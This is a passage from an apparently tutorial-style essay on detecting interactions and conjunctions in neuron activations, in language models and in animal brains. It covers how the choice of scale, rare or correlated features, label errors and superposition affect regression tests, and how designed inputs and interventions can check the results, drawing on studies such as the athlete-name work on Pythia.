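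On an interaction plot, the lines for a strict AND touch where B is absent, because A makes no difference there. But Loftus notes that his rule assumes a strictly increasing function that never reaches a floor. ReLU has a floor at zero, which is how it turns a sum into an AND. Wagenmakers and colleagues call interactions with touching lines "borderline nonremovable" because they depend on two conditions being exactly equal, which is hard to establish from data. In their review of 66 interactions from one volume of a psychology journal, 42 were borderline and only four had lines that clearly crossed.

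For two binary features, an interaction is removable if it is smaller than both main effects. *Buy three but get only two* shows that the smallest of these three effects is always uninterpretable when the true scale is unknown. They are in the same units if each main effect is the feature's average effect over the presence and absence of the other feature, and the interaction is half of the interaction contrast. For ReLU(A + B − 0.5), the main effects are both 0.75 and the interaction is 0.25, so the interaction is removable. A perfect AND is a borderline case because all three are 0.5.

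Interpretability researchers have an advantage over psychologists here, because they know the activation function and can read the pre-activation. They also have a clearer basis for choosing a scale. Mean activations of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a contrast of 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, which disappears on a log scale. But the next layer receives the activations, not their logarithms, so the contrast of 2 matters for the neuron's effect on the rest of the network.

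Simplifying the activations before the analysis can create an interaction. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists binary outcomes and scales with a floor or ceiling among the cases where the choice of scale makes interactions appear or disappear. Suppose a neuron adds two features, so its activation is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either alone and 2 with both. If a researcher records only whether the neuron is active, the values become 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is an OR. If the researcher counts it as active only above 1.5, they become 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is a perfect AND.

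If each feature has at least three levels, it is possible to show that some interactions remain under every increasing change of scale. Write (i, j) for the activation at level i of A and level j of B. Suppose (2, 3) is greater than (3, 2), and (1, 2) is greater than (2, 1). If the activation is an increasing function of a sum of one term for A and one for B, then (1, 3) must be greater than (3, 1), because adding the two inequalities cancels the level 2 terms. In an example from Loftus, (2, 3) is 0.70 and (3, 2) is 0.65, and (1, 2) is 0.45 and (2, 1) is 0.35, but (1, 3) is 0.50 and (3, 1) is 0.55, so no increasing function of such a sum can produce these values. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) offers a statistical test for removable interactions, which is useful because noise alone could reverse such a close comparison.

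Neuroscientists have another way to study how a cell combines its inputs when its output function is unknown. *The iso-response method* describes experiments that search for different combinations of inputs that produce the same firing rate. In one experiment on cells in the visual cortex of macaques, the inputs were signals from the three types of colour-sensitive cone in the eye. If a cell takes a weighted sum of two inputs and then applies any increasing function, the combinations with equal responses lie on a straight line, whereas they lie on a curve if the cell multiplies the inputs. The method can also be used on a gated neuron, which has no single pre-activation to record.

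### Omitted features and features created by joining parts

A neuron may respond to a third feature that mostly occurs when A and B are both present. In an invented dataset, 70% of texts that contain both "Michael" and "Jordan" are about basketball, compared with 5% of texts with either name alone and 2% of texts with neither. A neuron has an activation of 1 on basketball texts and 0 on all others, so its mean activation in each group equals the proportion of basketball texts, and the contrast is 0.70 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.62. New documents will give about the same result, because basketball texts will be about as common in each group.

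Adding basketball to the regression as a third feature reduces b3 to zero. This fails if every text with both names is about basketball and no other text is, because the third feature is then identical to the product. The researcher has to find or write texts that separate the two, for example about the statistician Michael Jordan. If the third feature is instead "mentions the basketball player Michael Jordan", it already includes the conjunction, and adding it would remove the interaction even from a neuron that detects the two names together.

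Joining two parts can also create a new feature that neither part has alone. A horizontal and a vertical line form a corner when they touch, so a neuron that detects corners will seem to detect the conjunction of the lines. Sripati and Olson (2010), in *Responses to Compound Objects in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, raised this objection to earlier evidence from a brain area involved in recognising objects, most of which came from images whose parts were touching or very close together. They found that responses to separate parts were very nearly additive, while touching parts produced larger but still weak departures from additivity.

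The same problem can affect the examples with only one feature. *Symmetric Objects Become Special in Perception Because of Generic Computations in Neurons* explains that an isolated part has extra features where it was separated from the whole, so a neuron's response to it may not carry over to the whole object. The experimenters therefore showed the monkeys only whole objects, made from different combinations of parts, and estimated each part's contribution from the responses to these objects. The predicted and actual responses had an average correlation of 0.68 across 180 neurons.

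A similar approach works for text. Deleting a word to remove a feature can also make the sentence ungrammatical, but replacing "Michael" with "Peter", "Jordan" with "Smith", both, or neither gives four complete names. The interaction contrast has the same formula as before. A researcher can then insert other words between the two features to check whether the interaction depends on their being adjacent.

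### Why small interactions may be common

A trained network may contain many weak interactions that no one would call conjunctions. If a neuron has a curved activation function, any two features that both affect it will interact to some degree. Suppose A and B each add 0.1 to the pre-activation of a GELU neuron, which is otherwise zero. The activation is 0.054 with either feature alone and 0.116 with both, so the interaction contrast, the amount by which the joint activation exceeds the sum of the separate ones, is 0.008. With a million independent examples spread evenly over the four groups and a residual standard deviation of 0.5, this contrast is about four standard errors from zero, but including the interaction term raises R² by only about 0.00002.

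Larger interactions can also be incidental. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* describes a layer that computes the AND of every pair of its input features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that each ReLU neuron in this construction receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, and that later layers recover each AND by combining many neurons. A neuron that receives 50 features has a contrast of 1 for each of their 1,225 pairs when its other inputs are absent. "Detects A and B" is true of this neuron, but so are 1,224 similar descriptions. If one of the other 48 features is always present, it cancels the bias, and the contrast for A and B falls to 0.

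This may not require training. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a small network on the same problem with the first layer fixed at random weights, and linear combinations of its neurons could still approximate the ANDs in much the same pattern as before. The paper suggests that a linear readout can recover any logical function of the features, with some error, if the features are sparse and their directions are random enough.

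In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) trained linear probes, classifiers that use a weighted sum of a model's internal state, on a real language model, Llama-2-13B, using statements about the locations of cities. Half the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained a negation. He saw no reason for the model to compute the XOR of "Alice" and "not" (whether exactly one was present), and he expected the probes to fail. Instead, their accuracy on held-out statements was perfect or nearly perfect for every XOR he tried.

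This result requires interactions in the internal state. If the state were additive, the probe's scores for "both" and "neither" would add up to the same total as its scores for each feature alone, as with the real and mixed names of the basketball players, so no cut-off could separate the two pairs. But a probe can classify well using a small, consistent difference, so high accuracy is little evidence of the interaction's size. The XOR accounted for much less of the variation in the model's state than the two features did. A reader who tried a similar test on another model got over 90% accuracy for the individual features but at most 75% for their XOR.

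After repeating the test on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, Marks doubted that the XORs were an accident of passing features through many nonlinear layers. He favored the idea that the model computes many useful features, each slightly correlated with the joint presence of A and B, and that a probe can add up these weak signals. Another suggestion in the discussion was that neurons shared by A and B respond a little differently to A when B is already present. If either of these last two explanations is right, a researcher who tests enough pairs on enough data should expect to find many small, reliable interactions in neurons that have no special role in detecting those pairs.

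A report of an interaction should therefore compare its size with the neuron's usual range of activation and show all four means. The following invented neurons all have a contrast of 1.

| Response | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mostly additive | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Active only when both are absent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active when A and B match | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

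A neuron that is active only when both features are absent is ReLU(1 − A − B). Either feature alone reduces its activation to zero, so adding the other has no further effect. Some neurons in the brain respond to whether two features match. *Coding of relative size in monkey inferotemporal cortex* tested 103 neurons on shapes made of two parts, each shown at two sizes, and looked for interactions in which a neuron responded similarly when both parts were small and when both were large. Such a neuron responds to the relative size of the parts rather than to a conjunction of two particular sizes.

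Interactions in the brain can also be negative. In *Integration of head and body orientations in the macaque superior temporal sulcus*, neurons' responses to a picture of a whole monkey were typically smaller than the sum of their responses to its head and body. Some neurons responded to the head or the body alone but not to the whole monkey, which is the reverse of a conjunction.

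## Conjunctions that the regression misses

A neuron can be non-additive even when its interaction gain is near zero. The larger model's disadvantage on new data can hide a small interaction, and even a strong conjunction can leave R² almost unchanged if its two features rarely occur together.

### Rare features

For two independent features coded as 0 or 1, the interaction gain with unlimited data is

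b3² × p(1−p)q(1−q) / Var(y),

where p and q are the features' frequencies and Var(y) is the variance of the neuron's activation. Suppose each feature occurs in 2% of inputs, neither has any effect alone, and the two together raise the activation by 1. If Var(y) is 0.04, the gain is 0.0196²/0.04, or about 0.01. The activation has a standard deviation of 0.2, so this strict AND raises it by five standard deviations. R² barely moves because only one input in 2,500 contains both features.

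The next table gives the gain from the same AND at other frequencies, assuming that everything else that affects the neuron has a variance of 0.04.

| Frequency of each feature | Inputs with both | Interaction gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 4 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 0.16 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.01 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 40,000 | 0.0006 |

For rare features, it is better to measure the error only on inputs where both features are present. At a frequency of 2%, the additive model predicts an activation of about 0.04 on these inputs, but the true mean is 1. Its mean squared error on them is about 0.96, compared with 0.04 for the interaction model. The interaction term therefore removes 96% of the error on the inputs that matter for the hypothesis, but only 1% of the error overall.

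The other useful measure is the interaction contrast with its confidence interval. With 10,000 independent examples, the standard error of b3 would be about 0.1 if activations vary as much on examples with both features as on the rest, so an estimate of 1 would have a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.2.

The interval for b3 also shows what a null result rules out. If b3 is 0.05 with an interval from −0.05 to 0.15, the neuron is not a strict AND with a joint response of 1. If the interval runs from −0.9 to 1.1, the data are compatible with a strict AND, no interaction, or a large negative interaction. The interaction gain could be close to zero in both cases.

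### Graded features with few extreme values

Graded features have a similar problem, since most inputs have middling values of both. McClelland and Judd (1993), in *Statistical Difficulties of Detecting Interactions and Moderator Effects*, asked why psychologists often find interactions in experiments but rarely in field studies, which measure people as they are. They simulated both kinds of study with 100 observations each and the same interaction coefficient and noise level. In the experiments, both variables were always at −1 or 1, with equal numbers in the four combinations. In the field studies, the variables followed a bell curve between the same limits. The interaction was statistically significant in 74% of the experiments and 9% of the field studies.

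The difference comes from the part of the product that the main effects cannot predict. That part's variance was 1 in the experiments and about 0.05 in the field studies, so a field study would need about 1,900 observations to estimate the interaction as precisely as an experiment with 100. It would need only about 400 to match the experiment's precision for a main effect.

McClelland and Judd also analysed real data on 1,646 adolescents. Risk factors predicted problem behaviour, and protective factors weakened this relationship. At the highest level of protection, the estimated effect of risk was almost zero. The interaction was therefore about as large as the theory allowed, because a larger one would have meant that risk factors improved the behaviour of the best-protected adolescents. But adding it to the regression removed only 1% of the remaining error. McClelland and Judd calculated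 that the same coefficient would have removed 21.7% if the adolescents had been spread equally over the four combinations of minimum or maximum risk and protection, whereas no adolescent in the sample had the maximum of both.

When features are graded, adding inputs with extreme values of both helps the regression detect a conjunction, just as adding joint examples does for binary features, although McClelland and Judd note that this inflates the model's overall R². Splitting a graded feature into "high" and "low" at its median doesn't have the same benefit, because it doesn't make the inputs more extreme. Discarding inputs with intermediate values doesn't help, since keeping them never makes the estimate less precise.

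Interactions are not always harder to detect than main effects. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from a Cambridge brain research unit, replies to McClelland and Judd with its own simulations. In a balanced experiment where the two main effects and the interaction had equal coefficients, each was significant about 35% of the time. A strict AND is an example of this. If a and b are the two features coded as −1 and 1, the AND equals

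0.25 + 0.25a + 0.25b + 0.25ab.

With equal numbers of inputs in the four groups, the interaction of a strict AND is exactly as easy to detect as either main effect. Its interaction contrast is twice as large as each feature's average effect, so the earlier rule of 16 times as much data, which assumes a contrast half as large, doesn't apply. When the regression fails to detect a strict AND, the cause is therefore usually the mix of inputs or the quality of the labels.

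### Errors in the feature labels

Programs often label the features, and some of the labels are wrong. The reliability of a measured feature is the share of its variance that comes from the true feature. Suppose two features are independent and centred, and the errors in measuring them are independent of everything else. Then the variance of the product equals the product of the variances, for both the measured and the true features, so the product's reliability is the product of the two reliabilities. If each feature has a reliability of 0.7, the product's reliability is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The errors therefore reduce the variance explained by each main effect to 70% of its true value, but they reduce the interaction gain to 49%.

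Psychologists met this problem when they tested theories such as "performance equals ability times motivation" by multiplying people's test scores. Busemeyer and Jones, in *Analysis of Multiplicative Combination Rules* (1983), warned that multiplying the scores amplifies their errors so much that a real multiplicative effect may be undetectable. Kenny and Judd (1984) credit them with showing that products tend to be less reliable than the variables in them. In one of MRC CBU's simulations, the measurement errors had twice the standard deviation of the features, so each feature had a reliability of 0.2 and their product had a reliability of 0.04. The interaction was harder to detect than the main effects.

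False positives are especially a problem for rare features. Suppose a program marks every text that contains a feature occurring in 2% of texts, but also marks 2% of the texts without it. It labels 98% of texts correctly, but only half of the texts it marks contain the feature. If it is equally accurate for a second, independent feature, only a quarter of the texts it marks with both features contain both. The measured contrast of a strict AND would then be about 0.25 instead of 1, and the interaction gain would drop from about 0.01 to 0.002.

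Missed instances affect the contrast less in this case. If the program finds only 70% of the real instances of each feature but marks no false ones, every text it marks with both features does contain both. The contrast stays close to 1, but the program finds only about half of the joint examples. Since the joint group is usually small, a researcher can check its labels by hand before concluding that there is no interaction.

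### Interactions absorbed by correlated features

When features are correlated, the additive model can explain part of an interaction by adjusting its own coefficients. Safaai and Sabatini (2026), in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*, analyse this problem for brain cells that are either active or inactive at each moment. Let xi and xj be two features coded as 0 or 1, with frequencies pi and pj, and let di = xi − pi and dj = xj − pj be the centred features. The identity used earlier for centring shows that the additive model already contains every part of the product xixj except didj. Whether it can also explain some of didj depends on the covariance of didj with the features. Since di has a mean of zero,

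Cov(didj, di) = E[di²dj],

where E is the average over inputs. A binary feature equals its own square, so

di² = xi − 2pixi + pi² = (1 − 2pi)di + pi(1 − pi).

Multiplying by dj and averaging removes the last term, because dj also has a mean of zero. This leaves

Cov(didj, di) = (1 − 2pi)Cov(xi, xj).

The covariance is zero if the features are uncorrelated or if xi has a frequency of 0.5. For a feature with a frequency of 0.02, the factor 1 − 2pi is 0.96, so this covariance is nearly equal to the covariance between the two features.

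In an invented example, a neuron is a noiseless AND gate on two features, each present in 10% of inputs. If the features are independent, 1% of inputs contain both and the additive R² is 0.18. If 5% contain both, the features have a correlation of 0.44 and the additive R² is 0.66. If 8% contain both, the correlation is 0.78 and the additive R² is 0.88. The interaction gain falls from 0.82 to 0.34 and then to 0.12, although the neuron has not changed. The interaction coefficient, b3, is 1 in all three cases. It is easier to estimate when 5% of inputs contain both features than when the features are independent, because there are five times as many joint examples.

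Safaai and Sabatini simulated a response that depended on 32 features only through the centred products of 120 pairs. They made each binary feature by applying a threshold to a normally distributed variable, so that the feature was present 20% of the time, and varied the correlation between these variables. They measured the share of the recoverable information about the response that an additive model captured. This share was 4% at a correlation of zero, 42% at 0.5 and 84% at 0.9. When they used the normal variables themselves as features, the share was about zero at every correlation, because a normal variable is symmetric around its mean.

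Safaai and Sabatini point out that cross-validation does not prevent this absorption, because held-out inputs have the same correlations as those used for fitting. Comparing the additive model with an interaction model is more informative. In their simulation, the interaction model predicted held-out responses better than the additive model did at every correlation, but this comparison detects only the part of the interaction that the additive model has not absorbed.

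### Changing the weights of the inputs

Safaai and Sabatini propose a further test. The researcher estimates the mean response to each combination of features, keeps these means fixed, and changes how much weight each combination gets when fitting the additive model. They compare three sets of weights:

- the observed frequencies of the combinations
- the frequencies that the combinations would have if the features were independent
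- equal weights for all combinations.

A truly additive response looks additive under all three. One of their simulations used four pairs of features, each of which raised the chance of a response when exactly one of its two features was present (an XOR). Both features of a pair occurred together only 0.5% of the time. The additive model captured 91% of the recoverable information under these frequencies and almost none under equal weights. When features rarely occur together, XOR is hard to distinguish from OR, which an additive model can then approximate well.

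For AND, equal weights can have the opposite effect. In the invented example where 5% of inputs contain both features, the additive R² is 0.66 with the observed frequencies, 0.18 if the features are treated as independent, and 0.67 with equal weights. A researcher who compared only 0.66 and 0.67 would see no sign of a conjunction. Safaai and Sabatini also show an AND-like response that looks additive under equal weights but not under the observed ones. The test detects when an additive fit depends on the mix of inputs, but a stable fit does not prove that the response is additive.

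Safaai and Sabatini applied it to recordings from CA1, a part of the hippocampus, in mice. The data covered 1,485 cells, and the median cell was active about 1.3% of the time, so 1 − 2p was about 0.97. Each test used one cell as the output and three input cells as its features, which gave eight combinations. They chose input cells that tended to be active together with the output cell, and kept only sets with enough examples of all eight combinations.

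This produced 776 sets. In 674 of them, the additive model captured at least half of the available information under the observed frequencies. Under equal weights, its share fell below half in 324 of the 674, or 48%. To check whether noise could explain the drop, Safaai and Sabatini simulated 13,480 sets with truly additive responses, and none showed it.

The selection favoured sets where absorption was likely, so the 48% does not estimate how common interactions are in the hippocampus. In a second analysis, Safaai and Sabatini chose input cells that were often active together and paired them with random output cells. The additive model passed the first threshold in 350 of 3,000 sets, and in 259 of those it fell below half under equal weights. The effect therefore does not depend on choosing inputs related to the output, but this sample was also restricted to well-sampled inputs and successful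 additive fits.

Safaai and Sabatini also calculated an interaction contrast for each pair of input cells, using the log-odds of activity instead of its mean. In 673 of the 674 sets, the largest contrast was greater than expected from an additive response. The median of these largest contrasts was 2.50 in sets whose additive fit still held under equal weighting and 2.38 in the others, so reweighting did not separate additive responses from interactions. The contrast is the more direct test because it does not depend on how common each combination is. On the log-odds scale, it tests for departures from a model that adds the features inside a logistic activation function.

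### When no data of the same kind can decide

If one of the four groups is empty, no amount of similar data can reveal an interaction, because the product is then a linear function of the features:

- If no input has both features, AB = 0.
- If no input has only A, AB = A.
- If no input has only B, AB = B.
- If every input has at least one feature, AB = A + B − 1.

The interaction gain is exactly zero in each case. For example, if A is "mentions a city" and B is "mentions Paris, the French capital", no text has B without A, so the regression can't distinguish a neuron that responds to B alone from one that responds to the conjunction of A and B.

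A third feature can cause the same problem even when all four groups contain plenty of examples. Safaai and Sabatini consider data in which x3 = x1x2 for every input. A neuron that responds to the conjunction of x1 and x2 then has the same activations as one that responds only to x3. An additive model that includes x3 fits both neurons perfectly, so adding x1x2 does not improve the fit. An unobserved cause that affects both x3 and the neuron could also explain the data. Collecting more data will not help as long as x3 always equals x1x2.

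The regression can easily miss a conjunction when a list of features for a language model includes both words and phrases. If x1 is "the previous word is *social*", x2 is "the current word is *security*" and x3 is the phrase itself, then x3 is by definition the product of x1 and x2. A researcher who includes all three will find no interaction gain, even for a perfect detector of the two words together.

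### Many conjunctions in one neuron

A network can also compute a conjunction without giving it a neuron of its own. Interpretability researchers use the term superposition for the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons, by spreading each feature over many neurons. The layer described earlier from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, which computes the AND of every pair of features, works in this way. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so for any pair A and B in the subset its pre-activation is

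(A + B − 1) + the number of other connected features present.

The first part is the usual AND gate, and the rest is interference. A later layer can recover the AND of A and B by averaging the activations of all neurons connected to both. These neurons share A and B but otherwise have mostly different inputs, so averaging reduces the interference.

Suppose there are 500 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron is connected to each feature with probability 0.1. There are 124,750 pairs of features, far more than there are neurons. For any two features A and B, about 100 neurons are connected to both, and about 10 of those are also connected to any given third feature, C.

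| Features present | Average activation of the 100 neurons | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | about 0.1 | 0 |
| A, B and C | about 1.1 | 1 |

The method works only if few features are present at once. The paper proves that, for a fixed error and a fixed maximum number of features present at once, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the total number of features. The proof assumes that the layer receives each feature as a separate input. If the inputs are in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly with the square root of the total number of features.

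A regression on one of these neurons would find very little for any particular pair. Suppose that the 50 features of the neuron in the earlier example are each independently present in 2% of inputs. Its contrast for A and B is 1 only when the other 48 features are all absent, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.98⁴⁸, or about 0.38. The variance of the neuron's activation is about 0.48, and the gain formula gives

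0.38² × 0.0196² / 0.48 ≈ 0.0001.

Main effects explain about 80% of the variance, all 1,225 pairs together explain 14%, and larger combinations explain the rest. The network would compute the AND of A and B accurately, but adding that pair's product to a regression on any one neuron would raise R² by only about 0.0001.

Some neurons that contribute to a conjunction may have no positive interaction. *Compressed Computation* trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, typically with 1,000 neurons and three inputs present at a time. In the trained network, every neuron contributed to every output, instead of having the sparse connections described above. Each neuron's weights clustered around one positive and one negative value, so for any pair of inputs, the neurons form four classes according to the signs of their two weights. The paper gives approximate activations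 for each class, ignoring interference from other inputs.

| Weights for A and B | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Positive for A, negative for B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Negative for A, positive for B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Both negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Neurons with two positive weights only add the features. Those with one positive and one negative weight have negative interactions, and those with two negative weights are active only when both features are absent. But adding the first and last rows, subtracting the two middle rows and multiplying the result by four gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. A researcher who tested each neuron separately would find no conjunction, but the same regression on this weighted sum of neurons would give a contrast of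 1.

How often trained language models work this way is unclear. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* assumes binary features that are rarely present, and calls it an open question whether even a significant fraction of real features are that sparse. But it cites Gurnee and colleagues, who found that small groups of neurons represented some two-word phrases that no individual neuron did.

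## Checking the result with designed inputs, interventions and weights

A regression on natural text can use only the combinations of features that the text contains. A researcher with access to the network can also write inputs for the missing combinations, change the network's internal state while it runs, or examine its weights.

### Writing inputs for all four groups

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that is active on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word. Let A be "the token is *return*" and B be "the code is in Go". To test this pair, a researcher could write 50 short functions in Go, translate each into Python, and record the neuron's activation at "return" and at another word that both versions contain, such as "if". Each function then gives one example for each of the four groups, and these four examples have nearly the same content.

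The researcher computes the interaction contrast for each function and averages the 50 results. Suppose the activation in one function is 0.1 at "if" in Python, 0.3 at "return" in Python, 0.2 at "if" in Go and 2.4 at "return" in Go. The contrast is 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.0. If another function's subject matter raises all four activations by 0.5, its contrast is still 2.0. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 50 contrasts divided by √50. It is worth using several other languages and words, because otherwise the result holds only for the comparison with Python and "if".

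Equal groups need far fewer inputs than random sampling. In the earlier example of two features that each occur in 2% of inputs, 10,000 random inputs gave b3 a standard error of 0.51 residual standard deviations. With equal groups, 64 inputs (16 per group) give 0.50. Equal groups also make A and B uncorrelated, so the additive model can't fit the part of the product that the main effects don't explain. Matching helps with omitted features, because a function's subject is the same in all four groups.

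Designed inputs cannot fill a group that is empty by definition, such as texts that mention Paris but no city. An edit may also change more than the intended feature. Translating Go into Python, for example, also changes the punctuation and indentation, and the neuron may respond to those. A second edit that changes the same feature in another way, such as translating into Java, is a useful check. Even a sensible label may not match what the neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues report that many code neurons are inactive inside comments, and that a neuron for French text is also active on French names in other languages. Designed inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data, and their R² does not apply to natural text, where the combinations occur at different frequencies.

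Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, used four kinds of text, formal or informal and emotional or neutral, to look for learned features of OpenLLaMA-3B that respond to combinations of the two properties. Claflin then fixed one such feature at several values and measured how the model's preference for each kind of word changed, using words such as "consequently" (formal, neutral) and "totally" (informal, emotional). The effects on the four kinds of word were not additive (interaction p = 0.027). This is modest evidence, because Claflin chose the feature from 7,500 for its sensitivity to the four kinds of text, and another language model wrote both the texts and the word lists.

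### The athlete-name study

The best worked example of a designed test on neurons is a 2023 Google DeepMind study of how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls from an athlete's name whether they play baseball, basketball or American football. The team used 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They note that the model probably guessed correctly by luck for some of these athletes.

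For two-token names, the team could replace the model's first two layers with a sum of two lists of numbers, one for the first name and one for the surname. Five MLP layers, which contain a language model's neurons, then processed this sum. A linear classifier built from the weights of a later attention head, L16H20, extracted the sport. This simplified model was right for 86% of the athletes. Since its input is a plain sum, any conjunction of first name and surname must arise within the five MLP layers.

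The team's simplest hypothesis was that many neurons each compute an AND directly from an athlete's first and last names. One neuron might be active for several athletes and for wrong combinations such as Tim Jordan. But each athlete would activate a different set of neurons, so the errors would average out when the model added up the neurons' contributions.

To test this, the team combined about 100 first names with about 100 surnames and computed the interaction contrast, which they call the "non-linear excess", for each athlete. They credit the idea to then unpublished work by Lovis Heindrich and Lucia Quirke. For Michael Jordan, the group with both features contains one name, each group with only one feature contains about 100, and the group with neither contains about 10,000.

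If a researcher fits an additive model to such a grid, with a separate effect for each first name and each surname, the contrast for Michael Jordan equals the model's error on his name multiplied by (100/99)², or about 1.02. The model's errors average zero in every row and column, so some names will have positive contrasts even if nothing distinguishes them. A positive contrast for an athlete is therefore notable only if it is large compared with those of other names.

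The team measured each contrast before and after the GELU and took the change as the neuron's contribution. The table illustrates this with three invented neurons, using ReLU instead of GELU for simplicity. The four values are for neither name, the first name only, the surname only and both.

| Neuron | Pre-activations | Contrast before | Activations | Contrast after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
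| Computes the conjunction | −1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes it on | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Never active | −3, −1, −1, −1 | −2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last neuron has the largest change, although it is never active. The team found many neurons like this, so they set negative contrasts before the GELU to zero, which they call clamping. This makes the last neuron's change 0. For each athlete, they kept only the neurons with a positive change, multiplied each change by the neuron's direct effect on L16H20, and added the results. They divided this sum by the total effect of the non-linear excess on the classifier.

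The median ratio was about 23%. It should have been close to 100% if the neurons that act directly on L16H20 had computed the conjunctions themselves. The team concluded that many of these neurons receive conjunctions that earlier layers computed. The other 77% need not come from the first of the five layers, because a conjunction computed in any of them counts as inherited once it passes through a later neuron.

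The team had reservations about this experiment. They were wary of relying on a measure as complex as a difference of differences of differences. They also made many subjective choices about filtering and combining neurons, though they report informally that the result was robust to them. Clamping may also be wrong, because a GELU neuron could implement an AND with its negative values, by giving a slightly negative activation for each single name and zero for the full name. Their attempts to allow for this did not bring the ratio close to 100%.

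Testing the measure on a network whose contents are known would help. Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) describes how to construct MLPs that are guaranteed to store a chosen set of facts correctly. If a researcher could store facts about two-part names in a single such layer, that layer would have to compute every conjunction itself, and the ratio should be close to 100%.

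Two simpler experiments also counted against the hypothesis. When the team replaced the signal from one MLP layer to a later one with its average, performance dropped significantly, especially for signals from the first of the five layers. They also replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time, and tested the effect on nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan. If the same AND neurons served every fact, a neuron that mattered for one fact should have mattered for the others. But the correlations between neurons' effects on different facts were very low, except for a moderate one between two facts that were both years.

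The team also tested whole layers by swapping the surnames of two athletes. If a layer is additive, its outputs for the two real names have the same sum as its outputs for the two swapped names, as with the basketball neuron's pre-activations. The distance between the two sums is the length of the interaction contrast for the whole output. The team scaled this distance so that 0 means additive and 1 means the swapped names are no closer than arbitrary unknown names. Most MLP layers scored 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 after the team shuffled their weights, so training had made the layers less additive. However, the scores were about the same for pairs of unknown names, which suggests that much of the interaction does not depend on knowing particular athletes.

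Fame is another possible explanation for a positive contrast. Michael Jordan's name is famous, and nearly all the other combinations in his grid are not. The team found that MLP outputs were larger for known names than for unknown ones. A neuron that is active for every famous name would have a contrast of about 1 for Michael Jordan, as would one that detects only him. To tell these two kinds of neuron apart, a researcher has to compare him with other famous people.

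### Finding the layer that computes a conjunction

The same approach works for any neuron and any pair of features. The first step is to measure the contrast before and after the activation function on matched inputs. If the contrast is already present in the pre-activation, the next step is to find which earlier layers it came from.

In most language models, a layer's input is a running total, called the residual stream, to which every earlier layer has added its output. The pre-activation of an ungated neuron is a weighted sum of this total, so its contrast is the sum of the contrasts that the earlier layers contribute:

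contrast of w·x = w·(contrast of layer 1's output) + w·(contrast of layer 2's output) + …

In an invented example, a neuron in layer 6 has a pre-activation contrast of 1.2, of which layer 3 contributes 0.9 and layer 4 contributes 0.3. The researcher would then test the neurons in layer 3. Normalisation complicates this breakdown because its divisor differs between the four groups. One solution is to use the average divisor for all four groups. Any difference between the sum of the contributions and the actual contrast is then due to normalisation.

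### Removing features separately and together

The decomposition shows where a conjunction is present, but the neuron may be responding to something else that changes with it. To test what the neuron uses, a researcher can change x directly. Let x00 be the average input to the neuron with neither feature. Let dA be the change in x when only A is present, dB the change when only B is present, and c the interaction contrast of x. By the definition of c,

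x with both features = x00 + dA + dB + c.

If the earlier layers have not computed the conjunction, c is zero. The researcher can estimate dA, dB and c on some of the matched inputs, subtract any combination of them from the held-out inputs, and record the neuron's activation. The table compares an AND gate that ignores c with a neuron that responds only to c.

| Parts left in x | Computes the conjunction | Passes it on |
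|---|---|---|
| dA, dB and c | 1 | 1 |
| dA and dB | 1 | 0 |
| dA and c | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 |

The two neurons have the same activations on natural inputs but respond in opposite ways to these changes. Removing A at different layers also helps to locate the layer that computes the conjunction. If the researcher subtracts A before that layer, c never forms and both neurons become inactive, whereas subtracting A afterwards leaves the neuron that responds to c active.

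Removing one feature at a time is not enough to distinguish AND from addition. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed this problem for connections between a model's components by comparing two kinds of intervention. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces one component's activation with its value on an altered input, while denoising starts from a run on the altered input and restores one normal activation. Applying both interventions to two features gives the following results.

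| | AND | OR | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in activation on removing A, with B present | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rise in activation on adding A, with B absent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First row minus second row | 1 | −1 | 0 |

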